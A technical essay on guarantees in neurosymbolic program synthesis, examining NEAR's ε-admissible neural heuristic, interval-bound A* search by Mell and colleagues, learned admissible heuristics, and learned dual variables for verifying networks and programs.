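The argument for branch and bound runs the other way. If the incumbent costs $C$, the search discards $u$ only when $s(u) + h(u) > C$. Rearranging $\varepsilon$-admissibility gives $J(u) \ge h(u) - \varepsilon$, so the best completion of a discarded program costs

$$s(u) + J(u) \;\ge\; s(u) + h(u) - \varepsilon \;>\; C - \varepsilon$$

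A discarded program can beat the incumbent, but only by less than $\varepsilon$. These losses do not add up over many discards, because the incumbent's cost only falls during the search. The paper's derivation adds $\varepsilon$ where it should subtract it, but still arrives at the same $C - \varepsilon$.

Both results are useful only if someone knows $\varepsilon$. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so every heuristic with values in that range is $\varepsilon$-admissible for $\varepsilon = 1$. To justify a small $\varepsilon$, Shah and colleagues rely on the theorem that sufficiently large neural networks can approximate continuous functions as closely as desired. But the necessary size depends on the function and the accuracy required. NEAR fixes the size of its networks in advance, and the paper gives no value of $\varepsilon$ for them.

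Sampling adds another source of error, because the lemma uses the true prediction error but the search estimates it from training and validation data. Shah and colleagues argue that with enough data the estimate adds only a bounded error with high probability, so in practice even the guarantee about the search is statistical.

### Experiments on mice, flies and basketball players

The 2020 experiments covered four classification tasks. The first was to recognize sniffing in pairs of mice, and the second was to recognize frames of the mice labelled "other", which showed no behaviour of interest. The third was to assign one of seven actions to a recording of two fruit flies, and the fourth was to identify which basketball player had the ball. The training sets ranged from 5,339 fly recordings to 18,000 basketball sequences.

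Shah and colleagues compared NEAR with four other ways of searching the same language and with a recurrent network not restricted to that language. They scored programs by F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are right with the share of real cases found. The table gives mean F1 on test data over three runs.

| Method | Mouse, "sniff" | Mouse, "other" | Fly | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
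| Enumeration, simplest first | 0.221 | 0.762 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.281 | 0.715 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.338 | 0.749 | 0.857 | 0.729 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.181 | 0.768 | 0.868 | 0.853 |
| NEAR with A* | 0.369 | 0.764 | 0.885 | 0.918 |
| NEAR with branch and bound | 0.446 | 0.768 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Recurrent network | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.964 | 0.950 |

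NEAR beat the other searches on three tasks, and its branch-and-bound version tied with the genetic algorithm on the fourth. On sniffing, the A* version's standard deviation between runs was 0.114, far more than its lead of 0.031 over tree search. Shah and colleagues report a drop of at most 10% relative to the recurrent network, but the A* version was 11 points behind it on sniffing.

These scores show that NEAR found better programs than the competing methods in the time allowed. A search can do this even with a heuristic that often overestimates, so the scores don't show that the programs were within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

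The experiments also limited the search in ways that the guarantee does not cover. The frontier held at most 8 unfinished programs in the mouse tasks and 10 in the fly task, and the search considered at most 8 ways of extending any program. The proof for A* assumes that a program leading to the best one stays on the frontier, but a full frontier may drop it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up completeness for speed.

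A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suggested testing NEAR on synthetic data generated by known programs and checking $\varepsilon$-admissibility empirically. The published paper has no such check, and none seems to have appeared since.

### Training errs on the wrong side

The heuristic $h(u)$ is the minimum loss over all possible weights. Gradient descent finds one setting of the weights, with loss $\hat h(u)$, so $\hat h(u) \ge h(u)$. Safe pruning needs a lower bound on $J(u)$, but $\hat h(u)$ may be above or below $J(u)$.

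Suppose all structural costs are equal, so only the losses matter. An unfinished program would have a loss of 0.08 with the best possible weights, but training stops at 0.20. Its best completion has a loss of 0.15, and the incumbent has 0.17. A search using the true minimum would keep the unfinished program, because 0.08 is below 0.17. The real search compares 0.20 with 0.17 and discards the unfinished program, so it never reaches the completion with a loss of 0.15, which is better than the incumbent.

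The network could represent the lost program in this example, and the error came only from training. The trained value is $\varepsilon$-admissible here for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the search lost only 0.02. But calculating the 0.05 requires knowing the best completion, which is what the search is meant to find. NEAR's branch and bound left a small margin in the mouse tasks, where it multiplied the scores of unfinished programs by 0.975 before comparing them with a finished one. The same factor would reduce the 0.20 in this example to 0.195, which is still too high.

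Short training makes such overestimates more likely. In the mouse tasks, Shah and colleagues trained the hybrids for 6 passes through the data and the finished programs for 15. In the fly task, they used 6 and 25. Training the hybrids briefly saves time, since the search trains one for every unfinished program it scores, but the hybrids then tend to perform worse than they could.

Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024) make the same objection in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*. They write that NEAR's heuristic is admissible only if the networks can represent every program in the language, which requires very large networks, and if training reaches the global optimum, which gradient descent typically does not. They add that gradient descent cannot handle non-differentiable objectives such as accuracy and F1.

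Shah and colleagues got around the last problem by training with cross-entropy, a smooth loss, and then choosing programs by F1 error, which is 1 minus F1. But minimizing one does not always minimize the other. Suppose 30% of the frames in a set show sniffing, and the program cannot distinguish them from the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts a probability of 0.3, which becomes the label "no sniffing" at the usual cut-off of 0.5 and gives an F1 error of 1. A program that always answers "sniffing" has an F1 error of 0.54. Shah and colleagues gave sniffing frames 1.5 times the normal weight in the sniffing task, but that raises the prediction only to 0.39. So even perfect training on cross-entropy can give a hybrid a higher F1 error than a trivial program.

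The repair is to prove a lower bound on the hybrid's minimum, in the same measure that ranks the finished programs. Zero is always a valid bound, but it excludes no programs. Tighter bounds are hard to prove because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. If each hole held a simpler model with a convex training problem, dual variables would give a valid bound even before training finished, but such a model might not be able to represent every completion. Mell and colleagues bound the objective with intervals instead of using a network.

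### Large enough to cover, small enough to inform

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues discuss the trade-off in choosing the network's size. A network that is too weak cannot match some completions, so its minimum loss may exceed the true cost-to-go however long it trains. A network flexible enough to fit the data almost perfectly in any partial program has a loss close to zero everywhere. A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible, but it makes A* no better than breadth-first search. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for settings that gave an informative heuristic, which is sensible for a search but does not establish coverage.

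They also shrank the networks as the search went deeper, from 15 units to as few as 6 in the mouse tasks, reasoning that less of the program remained to be learned. This is plausible on average, but admissibility depends on the best completion of each unfinished program, and a single hard-to-approximate expression in a hole left late in the search may need more than six units.

One repair is to build the relaxation from the language itself. Since the experiments capped program depth at between 6 and 10, the holes could in principle hold a weighted mixture of all the expressions that still fit. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives any one of those expressions, so the mixture contains every completion and $\varepsilon$ is 0. But the number of expressions grows very quickly with depth. The mixture can also compute things that no single program can, so its minimum may be far too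 low to discard anything, and gradient descent may still stop above that minimum.

### From a low loss to a specification

Even an exact $h(u)$ would bound a loss averaged over data, so it could not rule out a violation on one input in 10,000.

A lower bound on an average can do the opposite, because the largest value is at least the average. Suppose $\zeta$ measured the share of allowed inputs on which a program breaks its specification. If $h(u)$ were greater than a known $\varepsilon$, every completion would break the specification on some input, and the search could discard them all with a proof. Such a proof would help little on the mouse data, because the labels are human judgements that no program in the language is likely to match on every frame.

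Synthesizers that bound a partial program's possible outputs can already prove that no completion will work, and so discard the program. *Optimal Neural Program Synthesis from Multimodal Specifications* (2020) does this for regular expressions. For instance, if an unfinished expression requires the text to end in 1, but an example it must match ends in 2, all its completions are ruled out. The system uses a neural model to rank programs and logical checks to eliminate the impossible ones.

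To certify every completion at once, the network's weights would take the place of the programs in the worst-case violation over the whole family, which then needs an upper bound of zero or less:

$$\max_{\omega}\,\max_{x \in X}\, v(u,\omega,x)$$

A very flexible network can output almost any number. For example, a controller that returns the smaller of a limit $t$ and the value of the hole never exceeds $t$, while a controller that adds the value of the hole to its input has no upper limit. Treating the hole as an arbitrary number gives the same two results, so the network adds no information.

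Choosing the network weights with the smallest worst-case violation does not help either. A flexible network can often meet a specification that no program in the language can, so its success is not evidence that a program could meet it. Tightening either bound requires holding the network to limits that the language imposes. For example, if every expression allowed in the hole returns a number between 0.5 and 1, confining the network's output to that range gives a much better upper bound. But someone has to derive those limits from the language first, and a limit that is too strict excludes real completions and makes the bound unsound.

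The last, simpler difficulty is that the neural heuristic no longer applies once there is a finished program to certify. Such a program has no holes left for a neural network to fill, so its score is its structural cost plus its loss.

At that point direct verification is the obvious choice. The sniffing program described above has nine parameters and labels each frame from five inputs, one distance and four acceleration values. An ACAS Xu network has the same number of inputs and far more parameters. A verifier built only for ReLU networks would not work on the program, because the smooth conditional multiplies a sigmoid by a weighted sum, but interval arithmetic that splits the input ranges would.

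Someone would still have to write the specification, perhaps that distant mice are never sniffing each other. Shah and colleagues interpret the program as labeling mice that are not close as sniffing when their accelerations are similar. The program would therefore probably fail this specification, and a verifier could return a distance and accelerations that violate it.

### Later uses of the lemma

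*NESTER* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) applied NEAR to estimating causal effects, such as the effect of a medicine on recovery. Its language has building blocks taken from neural networks designed for this task, and the search assembles them into a program. On the IHDP benchmark, the NEAR version had an average error of 0.05 on new data, compared with 0.13 for the best of 16 other methods. On data from a job-training programme, its error was 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the best competitors.

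NESTER's theory restates NEAR's lemma in a stronger form, in which the training loss itself is $\varepsilon$-admissible. But the proof defines $h(u)$ as the exact minimum, so it does not cover the loss that training actually returns. Reddy and Balasubramanian use the lemma to argue that NESTER can synthesize a program that approximates any continuous treatment effect to a chosen accuracy. Such a program may well exist in the language, but the claim that the search will find it relies on the lemma, whose proof has this gap.

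*Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders* (Zhan, Sun et al., 2021) used the heuristic to learn programs that summarize unlabelled recordings. The system starts with a neural encoder and replaces it with code, one grammar rule at a time. The paper describes the losses of the partly neural programs as underestimates of the losses of finished programs, but the system commits to the most promising extension and keeps no frontier of alternatives to return to. It can't easily keep one because the encoder supplies the labels and changes at every step, so earlier scores become obsolete.

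Greedy search loses the optimality guarantee even with an admissible heuristic, because it commits to one extension at each step. Suppose one extension has a relaxed loss of 0.05 and its best completion has a loss of 0.30, while another has a relaxed loss of 0.10 and its best completion has a loss of 0.12. Both relaxed losses are valid lower bounds. Greedy search picks the first extension and never returns to the second, whereas A* would return to the second after finding that the first one's completions were poor.

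### Learning heuristics that rarely overestimate

More recently, researchers have tried to train networks whose estimates stay below the true remaining cost, mostly on puzzles where that cost is a number of moves. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, also prove a sharper version of the search guarantee. If A\* can revisit a state when it finds a lower-cost route there, the excess cost of its solution is at most the largest overestimate on an optimal path, regardless of overestimates elsewhere. NEAR's proof has the same structure, since it applies $\varepsilon$-admissibility only to one program on the way to the best one.

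Futuhi and Sturtevant experimented with pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified cube in which, for example, only the corners matter. Because these distances never exceed those of the full puzzle, the tables are admissible heuristics, but they can be large. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to reproduce the tables with a loss that rewards probability placed on the true distance or below it. They compared these networks with others trained on ordinary cross-entropy and with compressed tables of about the same size.

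| Simplified cube | States | Overestimated, ordinary loss | Overestimated, new loss | Average estimate, new loss | Average estimate, compressed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 1.4% | 0.002% | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 0.2% | 0.00003% | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 9% | 0.009% | 6.92 | 6.68 |

The networks give higher average estimates than compressed tables of the same size, so they guide the search better. But the compressed tables never overestimate, because each group of merged entries keeps its lowest value. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner network as fully admissible, although the overestimation rate in their results corresponds to about 26 states. The 7-edge network overestimates about 10,000 states.

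A computer can repair these errors because the table is finite. It can compare the network's estimate with the exact distance in every state and store a correction for each overestimate, so the corrected heuristic is guaranteed to be admissible. NEAR has no such table, because its search space may be infinite and the true $J(u)$ is unknown.

Sahay (2026) tries to avoid using exact distances in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*. The method penalizes overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates and subtracts a safety offset from every prediction. To find the offset, Sahay scrambles solved puzzles with a known number of moves $d$ and takes the largest amount by which the network's prediction exceeds $d$. Sahay reports no observed overestimates and up to 83% fewer expanded states on a small Rubik's Cube.

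Some scrambles have solutions shorter than $d$, which makes the offset too small, although he gives this as the reason the offset is conservative. Suppose a 10-move scramble has a 6-move solution and the network predicts 8. The network overestimates by 2, but its prediction is below 10, so this scramble contributes nothing to the offset. Basing the offset on exact distances would avoid the problem, and it is feasible to compute them all for a puzzle as small as the 8-puzzle, which has 181,440 reachable positions.

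Calibrating NEAR against finished programs would run into the same difficulty, because the cost of any known completion is only an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, just as the scramble depth is only an upper bound on the true distance. Finding a completion that costs less than the heuristic predicts proves that the heuristic overestimates, but finding only completions that cost more doesn't prove that it doesn't. The check the NeurIPS reviewer suggested could therefore refute $\varepsilon$-admissibility for a given $\varepsilon$. Confirming it would require a language small enough to try every program and a proof that no parameters do better than the ones training found.

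## Replacing the neural estimate with interval bounds

Mell and colleagues think NEAR's estimate suffers because its networks are limited in size and imperfectly trained. Their synthesizer avoids both problems by training no networks. It still uses A* search over partial programs, but fills the holes with ranges of values instead of networks. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound on the score of any completion.

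NEAR minimizes a cost, but Mell and colleagues maximize a score such as accuracy or F1, so their heuristic is admissible only if it never falls below the best score that any completion can reach.

### Holes that carry a range

The running example labels each frame of a video from the distance $d$ between two mice. The partial program "map($d \le$ ??)" outputs "sniff" when $d$ is at most some threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 100. Even with only whole-number thresholds, there are 101 programs to test, or 10,201 if the program has two such constants. Ordinary pruning doesn't help much, because a single good threshold keeps the whole partial program in the search.

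Mell and colleagues therefore attach a range to the hole. The interval-constrained partial program "map($d \le$ ??$_{[50,100]}$)" stands for every program with a threshold from 50 to 100. The search can split it into one partial program for 50 to 75 and another for 75 to 100, then discard or postpone either half. The only formal requirement is that the parts together contain every program in the original, because the search could otherwise miss the best one. The parts may overlap, though this wastes some work.

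A hole without a range can still take any expression the language allows. Once the search restricts the hole to a constant, it gives the hole the widest range and starts splitting that range.

### From ranges to scores

Verifiers such as those used on ACAS Xu propagate intervals of inputs through a fixed network. Here the inputs are fixed training examples, and the intervals are over the program's unknown constants.

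Many operations need only a simple rule. If a function $f$ never decreases when one of its arguments increases, it is monotone, and its extreme values lie at the ends of the ranges:

$$\hat f\big([a_1,b_1],\dots,[a_k,b_k]\big) = \big[f(a_1,\dots,a_k),\; f(b_1,\dots,b_k)\big]$$

Mell and colleagues call $\hat f$ an interval transformer. For addition, it turns $[1,2]$ and $[3,5]$ into $[4,7]$. For a decreasing function, the ends swap. Using the ends also works for comparisons if "false" counts as less than "true", because $d \le \theta$ can only change from false to true as $\theta$ rises. The result is therefore "false" if the comparison is false at the top of $\theta$'s range, "true" if it is true at the bottom, and "unknown" otherwise.

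Multiplication is not monotone when negative numbers are allowed, so its transformer multiplies each end of one range by each end of the other and takes the smallest and largest of the four products. The paper's printed formula pairs some of the ends incorrectly. Taken literally, it gives $[0,0]$ for $[0,1]$ times $[0,1]$, which excludes the possible product of 1.

Applying such rules also to the score gives an interval that contains the score of every completion, which Mell and colleagues call the abstract objective. Suppose the only training video has two frames. The mice are 101 apart in the first, labelled "not sniff", and 65 apart in the second, labelled "sniff". With $\theta$ between 50 and 75, the program always labels the first frame correctly but may mislabel the second, so its accuracy lies between 1/2 and 1.

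| Range of $\theta$ | $101 \le \theta$ | $65 \le \theta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | false | unknown | [1/2, 1] |
| 0 to 50 | false | false | [1/2, 1/2] |
| 50 to 100 | false | unknown | [1/2, 1] |
| 50 to 75 | false | unknown | [1/2, 1] |
| 75 to 100 | false | true | [1, 1] |

The search starts with the full range and splits it at 50. The upper half has the higher upper bound, so the search splits that half next, at 75. Every threshold from 75 to 100 now has a guaranteed accuracy of 1, and no remaining range has a higher upper bound, so the search stops. These five interval calculations show that none of the infinitely many thresholds in the full range is more accurate than those from 75 to 100, although $\theta = 70$ is also right about both frames.

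### What the theorem guarantees

Let $F$ be the frontier, and let $L(u)$ and $U(u)$ be the lower and upper bounds on the scores of the completions of $u$. The search stops when

$$\max_{u \in F} U(u) - \max_{u \in F} L(u) \le \varepsilon$$

It then returns the partial program $\hat u$ with the highest lower bound. Theorem 3.3 in the paper states that every completion of $\hat u$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best program in the search space.

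The proof needs two facts. Splitting never loses a program, so the best program, with score $\phi^*$, is still a completion of something in the frontier. Its score therefore cannot exceed the highest upper bound. And any completion $p$ of $\hat u$ scores at least $L(\hat u)$, so

$$\text{score}(p) \;\ge\; L(\hat u) \;\ge\; \max_{u \in F} U(u) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \phi^* - \varepsilon$$

In NEAR's lemma, $\varepsilon$ is an unknown property of the networks. Here the user chooses $\varepsilon$ and the search checks it, so the guarantee no longer depends on an assumption about training.

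The check has to include the whole frontier, but the paper's pseudocode removes the most promising partial program just before the check. In the example, after the first split, it would remove the range from 50 to 100. Only the range from 0 to 50 would remain, and since both its bounds are 1/2, the search would stop and return programs with half the achievable accuracy. Checking before removing anything fixes the error, and the paper's worked example uses that order.

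In the experiments, Mell and colleagues got the lower bound by running the program at the midpoint of each range, rather than from the intervals. This takes little computation and is valid because the best score is at least the score of any program tested. In the example, it would end the search after one split, since the midpoint of 50 to 100 is a threshold of 75, which has an accuracy of 1. But the guarantee then applies only to the program tested, and not to others in the same range, such as a threshold of 55, which has an accuracy of 1/2.

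### Loose bounds and searches that never stop

The F1 score shows how intervals become too wide when a quantity appears more than once. With $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and $P$ frames that really show the behaviour,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + P}$$

Suppose $P$ is 10 and every prediction is still unknown. Interval arithmetic can use $TP = 10$ in the numerator and $TP = 0$ in the denominator, which gives an upper bound of 2, although F1 never exceeds 1. Mell and colleagues found this version useless in practice. They rewrote the formula so that $TP$ appears only once:

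$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{TP}{FP + P}$$

Since $2r/(1+r)$ is monotone in $r$, only the ends of the range of $r$ matter, and the upper bound falls to 1.

The rule for conditionals has the same weakness. It multiplies one branch by an indicator that the condition holds, multiplies the other by an indicator that it fails, and adds the results. If the condition is unknown, each indicator ranges from 0 to 1 independently. A conditional that returns 1 in both branches then gets the range $[0,2]$. Taking the smallest range that contains both branches would give exactly 1.

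The upper bound can also be loose when several frames share a constant. Suppose one frame has a distance of 60 and the label "not sniff", while another has a distance of 70 and the label "sniff". For $\theta$ between 50 and 75, the upper bound on accuracy is 1 because each frame, taken separately, could be classified correctly. But no single threshold classifies both correctly, so the best accuracy is 1/2. Splitting the range in the middle lowers the upper bound to 1/2 in each half.

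Splitting does not always let the search finish. If two frames both have a distance of 65 but opposite labels, every threshold has an accuracy of exactly 1/2. However, any range of thresholds with 65 strictly inside still gives accuracy bounds of $[0,1]$, and repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 100 always leaves one such range. In exact arithmetic, the search would therefore run forever for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2.

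Mell and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies only if the search stops. They can guarantee this by allowing only finitely many constants. The bounds also converge if the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes at a limited rate as the constants change, but accuracy and F1 are not, because they jump whenever a label flips. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023) proves a weaker result for Quivr, an earlier synthesizer that searches for queries that label every example correctly. Quivr sorts regions of constants into consistent, inconsistent and unknown. The total volume of the unknown regions shrinks to zero, although constants exactly on the boundary may stay unknown forever.

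Interval bounds are least informative for holes that any expression could fill. In "map(??)", the hole could produce any number on any frame, so the accuracy range is $[0,1]$. NEAR's network in the same hole might suggest that no function of a single frame fits the labels. The interval bound is sound, unlike the network's estimate, but it provides no guidance here.

The interval bound is tighter when the finished part of a program already decides some outputs. Suppose a query has the form "A and ??", there are two positive examples, and A rejects one of them. No completion can accept that example, so there is at most one true positive, and F1 is at most $2 \cdot 1/(1 + 0 + 2) = 2/3$.

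### Who supplies the interval rules

Mell and colleagues derived their transformers by hand, so a new language needs new ones, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the bound. *Automating Pruning in Top-Down Enumeration for Program Synthesis Problems with Monotonic Semantics* (Johnson, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) presents Moito, a tool that automates part of this work. For each operation in a language, Moito looks for an ordering of the values under which the operation is monotone. If it finds one, evaluating the operation at the ends of the ranges gives the transformer.

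On five benchmarks adapted from Mell and colleagues' two languages, Moito generated the rules that Mell and colleagues had written by hand. It also computed interval rules for 373 of 430 other benchmarks. However, it cannot prove that loops are monotone, and it does not optimize a score. Since F1 is not monotone in the predictions, the transformer for F1 would still need an algebraic step like the one above.

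Moito can also derive the range of a hole from the grammar. If a hole can only be filled with 0 or with the sum of 1 and another such expression, its value can never be negative. On ten tasks about the format of comma-separated files, Moito tried on average 0.1% as many programs with these derived ranges as without them. It was only 2.6 times as fast, partly because calculating with narrower ranges takes longer.

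Pruning sometimes takes more time than it saves. Moito solved 241 of the 430 benchmarks, compared with 217 for plain enumeration, but it was considerably slower on 48 of them. Johnson and colleagues explain that checking every partial program can take longer than searching through its completions, especially when the checks rule out few programs.

### Experiments without NEAR as a competitor

Mell and colleagues tested their method on 19 tasks. Two were NEAR's mouse tasks, "sniff" and "other", in NEAR's language. The remaining 17 came from Quivr, whose language describes trajectories, such as a car turning from one lane into another. Six involved mice, ten involved traffic and one involved ships. Each search used 100 trajectories, and the score was F1.

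Program size was also limited. In NEAR's language, structural cost could not exceed 4. This excluded conditionals, and therefore the sniffing program that NEAR had learned. Quivr queries could contain at most three predicates (basic conditions), of which at most two could have constants.

The first competitor was an adaptation of Metasketches, a framework for optimal synthesis built on an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Mell and colleagues used the solver to check whether some program scores at least 1/2, then at least 3/4 if so or 1/4 if not, and so on. Both methods ran until they had proved a program optimal. An earlier draft, Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2023), identifies the two tasks as the Quivr ship task and mouse sniffing. The solver was competitive on three or four trajectories, but its running time grew very steeply with more, and real datasets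 have hundreds or thousands.

The second competitor was breadth-first search, which explored the same partial programs without using the upper bounds to choose among them. The table gives the best F1 found after ten minutes and the proven upper limit for selected tasks.

| Task | A*, best found | A*, upper limit | Breadth-first, best found | Breadth-first, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, "sniff" | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
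| Mouse, "other" | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Quivr A (mice) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Quivr C (mice) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Quivr J (turning cars) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Quivr Q (cars driving close together) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across the 19 tasks, A* found a better program than breadth-first search on 11, an equally good one on six and a worse one on two. It was also much faster on the sniffing task, where it had an F1 of 0.52 after two minutes, compared with 0.22 for breadth-first search.

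The proofs of optimality were less impressive. Within ten minutes, A* had closed the gap on four tasks and breadth-first search on three. Those three were Quivr tasks on which both methods had found a program with an F1 of 1, which is the maximum possible score, so no bound was needed to show that the program was optimal. On the other 14 Quivr tasks, the upper limit was still 1, since one unexplored partial program with an upper bound of 1 is enough to keep it there. The intervals therefore gave an informative limit only on the two mouse tasks, although they helped the search find good programs on many of the others.

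Mell and colleagues did not run NEAR itself. Their F1 score of 0.53 on sniffing comes from the 100 videos used in the search, while Shah and colleagues' score for NEAR comes from separate test data and a search space that included conditionals. The two scores therefore don't show which method finds better programs in the same time.

Even a proof of optimality applies only to the given examples. The labels for Quivr task Q came from a query with four predicates, but the search allowed only three. The search still found a query with a perfect score on the 100 trajectories. This query is written differently from the one that produced the labels, and the two may disagree on other trajectories.

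### Certifying every program in a range

Mell and colleagues use their intervals to bound scores, but the same rules could certify a specification if the inputs had ranges, as the constants do. Suppose the mouse program must never output "sniff" when $d$ exceeds 80. It outputs "sniff" exactly when $\theta - d \ge 0$. If $\theta$ is between 50 and 75, the difference is below $75 - 80 = -5$, so the program never outputs "sniff" on these inputs. This one calculation certifies infinitely many programs, because the bound holds for every $\theta$ in the range and every $d$ above 80.

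For $\theta$ between 75 and 100, the upper bound on the difference is 20, so the result is "unknown". Some of these programs break the specification. With $\theta = 90$, an input of $d = 85$ produces "sniff". Others, such as $\theta = 78$, meet it. Splitting the range three times separates most of them:

| Range of $\theta$ | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 | all hold | $\theta$ stays below 80 |
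| 75 to 78.125 | all hold | $\theta$ stays below 80 |
| 78.125 to 81.25 | unknown | some thresholds are above 80 |
| 81.25 to 100 | all broken | every program outputs "sniff" at $d = 81$ |

Further halving shrinks the unknown range but never removes it, because 80 is never a midpoint. Splitting at 80 removes it in one step, because every threshold up to 80 meets the specification and every threshold above 80 breaks it at $d = \theta$.

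The range from 75 to 100 is also the range the search returned as optimal for accuracy. It contains $\theta = 90$, so proving that a program has the best possible score does not prove that it meets the specification. Combining the two calculations shows that every threshold from 75 to 80 is right about both training frames and never outputs "sniff" beyond a distance of 80.

Certifying a family of programs takes more work than certifying one program, because the parameters add dimensions to the region that the verifier has to split. For NEAR's sniffing program, cutting the ranges of all nine parameters and five inputs into ten parts each gives $10^{14}$ boxes, compared with $10^5$ when the parameters are fixed.

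## A network that predicts the proof: learned dual variables

A trained network can also help certify a program without risking soundness. In the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues, any choice of dual variables gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case violation, so a neural network can supply them. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses this in predictor-verifier training. A predictor network classifies images, and a verifier network takes the predictor's activations as input and outputs dual variables, from which a fixed formula computes the bound.

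### Why any dual variables give a valid bound

The predictor computes its layers in turn, $x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k)$, from the input $x_0$ to the label scores $x_K$. The violation is a linear function of the scores, $c^\top x_K + d$. Interval arithmetic supplies a range from $l_k$ to $u_k$ for every layer. The bound treats the layers as free variables within these ranges and adds a term for each equation that they may break:

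$$\zeta(\lambda) = \max_{x_0 \in X,\;\; l_k \le x_k \le u_k} \Big[\, c^\top x_K + d + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lambda_k^\top \big(x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k)\big) \Big]$$

For any $\lambda$, $\zeta(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the worst-case violation. In a real run of the network, every difference $x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k)$ is zero, so the bracket equals the violation. The maximum covers all real runs along with many impossible combinations, so it is at least the worst-case violation.

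The maximum is also easy to compute. After regrouping, each term involves only one layer, and in an activation layer, only one neuron. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, the term has the form $\mu z - \lambda \max(0,z)$. This function is linear on each side of zero, so its maximum is at $l$, $u$ or 0.

Take a single neuron with an input $x_0$ between −1 and 1 and an output $x_1 = \max(0,x_0)$ between 0 and 1. The specification limits the output to 1.5, so the violation is $x_1 - 1.5$. With the added term $\lambda(x_1 - \max(0,x_0))$, the bound becomes

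$$\zeta(\lambda) = -1.5 + \max_{0 \le x_1 \le 1} (1+\lambda)\,x_1 + \max_{-1 \le x_0 \le 1} \big(-\lambda \max(0,x_0)\big)$$

| $\lambda$ | First maximum | Second maximum | Bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | undecided |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | holds |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | holds |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | undecided |

The true worst-case violation is −0.5, and none of the bounds is below it. Any $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 0.5 proves the specification. A badly trained verifier may output a value outside this range, making the proof fail, but no output can produce a false proof. Poor training also raises NEAR's heuristic, which has to be a lower bound, so NEAR lacks this protection.

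Setting every dual variable to zero gives the ordinary interval bound, which happens to be exact for one neuron. Other values help when intervals lose the connection between neurons, as they did for the controller $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ with a limit of 1.5. Call the inputs of its two ReLUs $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$, and give these two equations the multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. With −1 as the multiplier for both ReLU equations, the bound is

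$$-1.5 + \max_{z_1}\big[\mu_1 z_1 + \max(0,z_1)\big] + \max_{z_2}\big[\mu_2 z_2 + \max(0,z_2)\big] + \max_{x}\,(\mu_2 - \mu_1)\,x$$

where all three variables range from −1 to 1. With $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0$, both brackets reach 1, and the bound is 0.5, as with intervals. With $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, each bracket reaches only $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the bound falls to −0.5, which proves the specification. The multipliers make it costly for $z_1$ and $z_2$ to be 1 at the same time, which no real input can achieve.

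### What the best dual variables can prove

The bound is convex in the dual variables, so a standard subgradient method can search for the best ones. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best bound equals the one from the linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron. So even a perfect verifier network can't produce a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. For the function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,2x-1)$ with a limit of 0.6, no dual variables can bring the bound on the violation below 0.15, so the proof still needs case splitting.

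Whatever the verifier network outputs, soundness also requires that the ranges $l_k$ and $u_k$ contain every value that can actually occur, and that the computer not underestimate the maximum. For unusual activation functions, Dvijotham and colleagues suggest dividing the interval into a grid and maximizing over its points. The true maximum may lie between grid points, so this is sound only with a margin that covers the possible error. Floating-point arithmetic also requires a margin.

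The formula works for any program, not just a neural network, as long as a computer can maximize the added terms over each of the program's steps. NEAR's sniffing program qualifies, even though its smooth conditional multiplies two changing quantities. With the multipliers fixed, the term for a product is linear in each factor, so its maximum over a box is at one of the four corners.

### Training the two networks together

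Dual variables for one image say little about the next, and solving an optimization problem for every training image in every step is slow. The verifier network spreads this cost over the whole dataset by learning to map activations to good dual variables. Dvijotham and colleagues tried three designs:

- The constant verifier always outputs zero, so it has nothing to learn and gives interval bounds.
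- The direct verifier has a separate small network for each layer. This network reads the layer's inputs and the label, passes them through 200 hidden units and outputs the layer's dual variables.
- The backward-forward verifier passes information from the last layer to the first and back again, because each term of the bound involves the dual variables of neighbouring layers.

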